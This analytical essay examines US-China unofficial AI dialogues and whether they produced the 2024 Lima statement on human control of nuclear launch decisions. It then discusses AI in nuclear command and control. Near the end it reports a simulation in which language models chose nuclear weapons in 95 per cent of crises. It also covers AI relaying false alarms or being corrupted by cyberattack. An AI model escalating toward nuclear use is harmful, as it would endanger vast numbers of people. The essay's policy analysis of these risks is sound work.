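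Hass and Kahl wrote that the unofficial (Track II) teams had worked discreetly partly so that the governments could gain the confidence to discuss AI directly. They thought that once official (Track I) talks began, the two tracks should inform each other and the experts should look for subjects on which officials could make progress. Xiao and Zhu expected officials to find military AI too sensitive, and proposed that the experts carry on discussing it in that case. The Geneva readouts don't mention weapons, which suggests that Xiao and Zhu were right. A month after Geneva, participants in Bali recommended that officials concentrate on shared concerns and hold more technical exchanges, but the Biden administration held no second official meeting.

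The participants cannot commit a government, but Edelman treats this limitation as an advantage. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, he argued that experts can explore an idea safely because governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. He said the talks rest on mutual interest, since the governments do not trust each other. But deniability also lets a government use an idea without saying where it came from, so outsiders have trouble telling a successful dialogue from an irrelevant one.

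The participants are also judging their own work. Xiao believes the dialogue met its original aims because the experts came to understand and trust each other. But the danger Meserole described was misunderstanding between governments, and trust among a few dozen specialists is at best a step towards reducing it. Hass's remark that progress is "very jagged" may well be true of diplomacy, but it is also hard to disprove, because people can always say that a meeting without results came just before a breakthrough.

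Xiao said that tension between the governments had held the work back and that new sanctions had made the discussions harder. But she and Zhu report that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. This counts in the dialogue's favour, because China tends to suspend official military channels in a crisis. Sceptics also worry about espionage. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing.

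The teams have also begun to publish joint papers, in which one expert makes a proposal and others reply. In the paper on military AI, Sisson proposes a way to decide which causes of an AI-driven crisis to tackle first, and Kahl replies that verifying any agreement would be very difficult because civilian and military AI software look the same from outside. Sisson emphasizes protecting civilians, as Forrest does, but that aim is too common in the laws of war to prove a funder's influence. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for AI models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and a hotline. Zheng Lefeng of Tsinghua replies that two countries alone cannot contain a technology that spreads so easily.

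Government decisions that came out of such talks are much harder to find. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University credits Track II dialogues with "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results at Woodside without Track II talks, which had made officials comfortable enough to recommend the subject to their leaders. That is plausible, but several dialogues were under way and any of them could have been responsible. At the January 2025 event, Kahl cited a more specific example, the principle of human control over nuclear launch decisions, which the experts had agreed on before Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima.

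## What did the nuclear agreement settle, and did the unofficial talks bring it about?

The nuclear agreement that Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024 is a single sentence. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. China had never said this before, NHPR reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024). The sentence doesn't mention AI, but the sentences around it address AI safety and the "prudent and responsible" development of military AI.

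The presidents signed no treaty or joint text. Each government put the nuclear sentence in its own readout, and the two versions matched more closely than they had after Woodside. China's main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints alongside the American one, omits the sentence on military AI. A Chinese spokesperson supplied it separately, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Neither government defined "human control", listed the systems it applied to or offered a way to verify compliance.

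Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement was a basic principle to build on, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Trump had won the presidential election earlier that month, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the next administration would honour the agreement.

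### The case for Brookings and Tsinghua

In their January 2024 roadmap for Brookings, ten months before Lima, Webster and Hass suggested the principle as an early win. That April, Hass and Kahl reported in a Brookings article that the experts in the Tsinghua dialogue already shared it. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl said he and his colleagues were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it.

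Kahl did not say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement, but others gave it credit. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, told the same audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". A later Brookings commentary, *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, credits five years of discussions in the dialogue with laying "the groundwork for this excellent policy decision", but gives no evidence for this.

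Forrest's version is the easiest to reject. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments must have started around the time of Woodside or earlier. The teams published their glossary only in August 2024, and the first six terms they discussed, in February of that year, included lethality and autonomous weapons but nothing specifically nuclear. The roadmap also deserves limited credit. It came out two months after Woodside, so Webster and Hass were probably recommending a goal that American officials were already pursuing.

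The dialogue's earlier rounds are more likely to have led to the agreement. Schneider recalled that her first set of scenarios included one on AI and nuclear use, and that the teams found they could discuss it. The teams were using such scenarios by October 2021, so they had raised the subject at least three years before Lima. But the participants have not said when they agreed on the principle, so it is unclear whether they did so before either government took it up.

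### What the governments were doing

The United States could have reached the idea without Brookings. In January 2021 a U.S. national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The commission also wanted Washington to discuss with China and Russia how AI affects crises. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington repeated the promise that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of U.S. nuclear policy.

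Kahl held the Pentagon's top policy post when the United States made both promises, so he and other Americans may have brought the principle from their government into the dialogue, rather than the other way round.

American officials also pressed China in public. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, the State Department's Paul Dean said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to The Japan Times (2024). He was also interested in a statement by all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The two governments may also have had a quieter official channel. Kimmel, a former U.S. diplomat, mentions in passing that they started a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

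China did not agree until late in the year. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently refused to endorse a document on military AI from a summit in Seoul, and asked how China had come to change its position. The document's wording on nuclear weapons was much the same as that of the three Western governments' 2022 promise. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing. When pressed, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left the journalists "to fill in the gaps".

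In 2026, Sullivan wrote that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. He also noted that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would publicly separate China from Russia. He called unofficial (Track II) talks valuable but no substitute for contact between governments, and he did not credit them with the Lima statement. The unofficial talks may have reduced Chinese suspicion of American motives, at least among the experts who took part, but it is harder to see how they could have made China more willing to differ with Russia.

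Chinese accounts also don't explain why China accepted the principle. The Foreign Ministry's overview just lists it among the "common understandings" reached in Lima. Both governments describe the AI passage as building on their official dialogue and on their support for each other's UN resolutions, and neither mentions unofficial talks.

Tsinghua's scholars have claimed less credit than their Brookings colleagues, though they had as much reason to. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, attributes the consensus to the two presidents and calls Track II an "important supplementary channel". A 2024 article in China-US Focus credits unofficial talks, including those between Brookings and Tsinghua, with laying a foundation for the official AI dialogue, but not with producing the nuclear consensus. Their restraint may be partly political, since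 a Chinese scholar has little to gain from suggesting that Xi adopted an idea developed with Americans.

Since Washington already had the policy, proof of influence would have to come mainly from Beijing. It could be a summary of the dialogue that a Chinese ministry used to prepare its position, or an official observer's account of how the discussions changed the advice to Xi. An American negotiator might also recall Chinese officials citing the experts' conclusions. The teams sent reports to both governments, so such evidence may exist, but none is public.

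The wording is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the agreement. The experts had agreed on human control of the "final decision", and the Lima statement also covers only the decision. The 2022 promise and the Seoul document also covered the steps that inform and execute it. The presidents' sentence is therefore closer to the experts' version than to the broader one American officials had been promoting. But negotiators could have arrived at the same narrow wording because China refused anything broader.

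Good evidence that Track II talks mattered would still not show which dialogue deserved the credit. Participants in a separate series that met in Thailand told DefenseScoop that they also briefed officials, sometimes "over a beer". The American team in that series discussed its plans with Pentagon offices before the May 2024 session. Kahl's cautious claim is accurate, since the experts reported their agreement before the presidents announced theirs. The stronger claim that the experts' talks laid the groundwork for the presidents' agreement is plausible but unproven.

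MacCarthy and Schonander think each government had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, without making its decision conditional on the other's, and that the two negotiated only the "timing and context of the announcement". On this reading, the dialogue could at most have made China more willing to say in public what it already believed.

This fits Sullivan's remark that there was no imminent danger, but it may understate what the negotiators had to settle. China had rejected one version of the principle and then accepted a narrower one, which suggests that the negotiators also had to work out its scope. And if Sullivan is right about Russia, making the statement with Washington had a downside for Beijing, even if China did not have to change its policy.

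### Would a machine have started a nuclear war?

The Brookings commentary that claims credit for the dialogue also defends the policy. It discusses what might have happened in three Cold War crises if a superpower had trained an AI system on the military doctrine of the day and let it decide.

The first is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union was sending nuclear-capable missiles and tactical nuclear weapons to the island. Almost all of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes, although they didn't know how many nuclear weapons were already there. Soviet troops in Cuba, or submarine commanders with nuclear torpedoes, might have retaliated. Kennedy instead ordered a naval quarantine and negotiated privately, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and to pledge never to invade Cuba. The author thinks that a machine following the doctrine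 of the time would have chosen the air strikes.

In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet sensors to give a false warning that five American intercontinental missiles would arrive within about 20 minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation.

About two months later, in NATO's Able Archer exercise, forces practised preparing for a nuclear attack and loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence couldn't tell that the warheads were fake, and Soviet forces readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, a U.S. Air Force general, realized what was happening and advised his superiors not to do the same. The author expects that an AI trained on standard procedures would have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

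These cases show that one person's judgement can matter a great deal in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The author chose crises in which people showed restraint, and imagined a machine that would follow doctrine rigidly. The author admits that it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have reached Petrov's conclusion. In the Cuban crisis, most of the humans wanted to attack too. The commentary also concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people, and that AI can serve as a check on human thinking.

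Later experiments give more direct evidence. Researchers at King's College London found that large language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A simulation can't show how a purpose-built military system would behave in a real crisis, but the result supports the author's caution about letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

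The Lima statement would have covered these crises only in part. The proposed strikes on Cuba were conventional, so an AI could have ordered them without taking a "decision to use nuclear weapons". The author recognizes this and wants the ban to include conventional attacks on nuclear forces. The other two cases show a gap that the commentary doesn't mention. Petrov and Perroots interpreted warnings and advised their superiors, but had no authority to launch anything. An AI in either role could have passed on a false alarm, and a human leader could then have ordered a nuclear strike without violating the Lima statement.

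### What does human control leave out?

The statement's critics focus mostly on these earlier steps. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that other dangers are more likely than a machine seizing control of the arsenal. AI can report threats that don't exist, produce conclusions that nobody can explain, or be compromised by a cyberattack. Officers with only minutes to act may trust it too much, or distrust it when it is right. All of this can happen while a human keeps the final say, and Saltini and Pan warn that promises of human control may create a false sense of security.

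They suggest borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation. Governments would agree on a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and estimate whether their systems stay below it. An analyst would start with a possible error, such as false data about an incoming missile, and work out how likely each safeguard is to miss it.

Suppose such an error occurs once every ten years, backup systems miss it one time in 1,000, and human operators miss it one time in 100. The annual risk is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is ten times the limit, even though humans check the data every time. The true risk could be higher, because operators may be less careful once they know the backup systems have found nothing wrong.

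Sun argues in the joint paper with Sisson that nobody can calculate such probabilities yet, because there is too little data on how military AI fails in practice. Saltini and Pan accept that the exercise may be infeasible, but think that learning that would be useful because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

Shanahan, the retired general from the Thailand series, is more worried about AI outside the nuclear system. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the U.S. Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and control, and that many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them. Leaders might make a nuclear decision without knowing that AI had shaped the intelligence they were given. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

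The American promise of 2022 partly addresses these concerns on paper, because it covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. China's closest equivalent is a 2025 white paper on arms control, which says that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons under control. It does not specifically address warning or advice.

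Even the American version allows AI a large role. The general in charge of U.S. nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", though always under human authority. As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or limits for such uses and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control "unrealistic", and thinks the two governments should also weigh AI's possible benefits there. He proposes that they divide nuclear operations into steps, assess the risk at each one and agree on red lines. This is fairly close to the critics' position, since neither Shanahan nor Saltini and Pan ask for a complete ban. Shanahan also notes that AI could improve early warning and make warheads safer.

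In his reply to Sisson, Sun also says that governments should have to demonstrate human control rather than assert it, because the human role often shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". That is a sensible standard, but a government would have to show a rival how its nuclear command works to meet it. Sun doubts that either country will be that open soon.

In the same joint paper, Kahl also proposes that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control. This would address a danger that the Lima statement does not cover. An attacker who corrupts a warning system could hide real missiles from a leader or show false ones, even if that leader controls the final decision. The new promise would be no easier to verify than the first, and probably harder to obtain. Neither military seems to have wanted a machine to make launch decisions,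 but either might want to disable its enemy's command system in a war.
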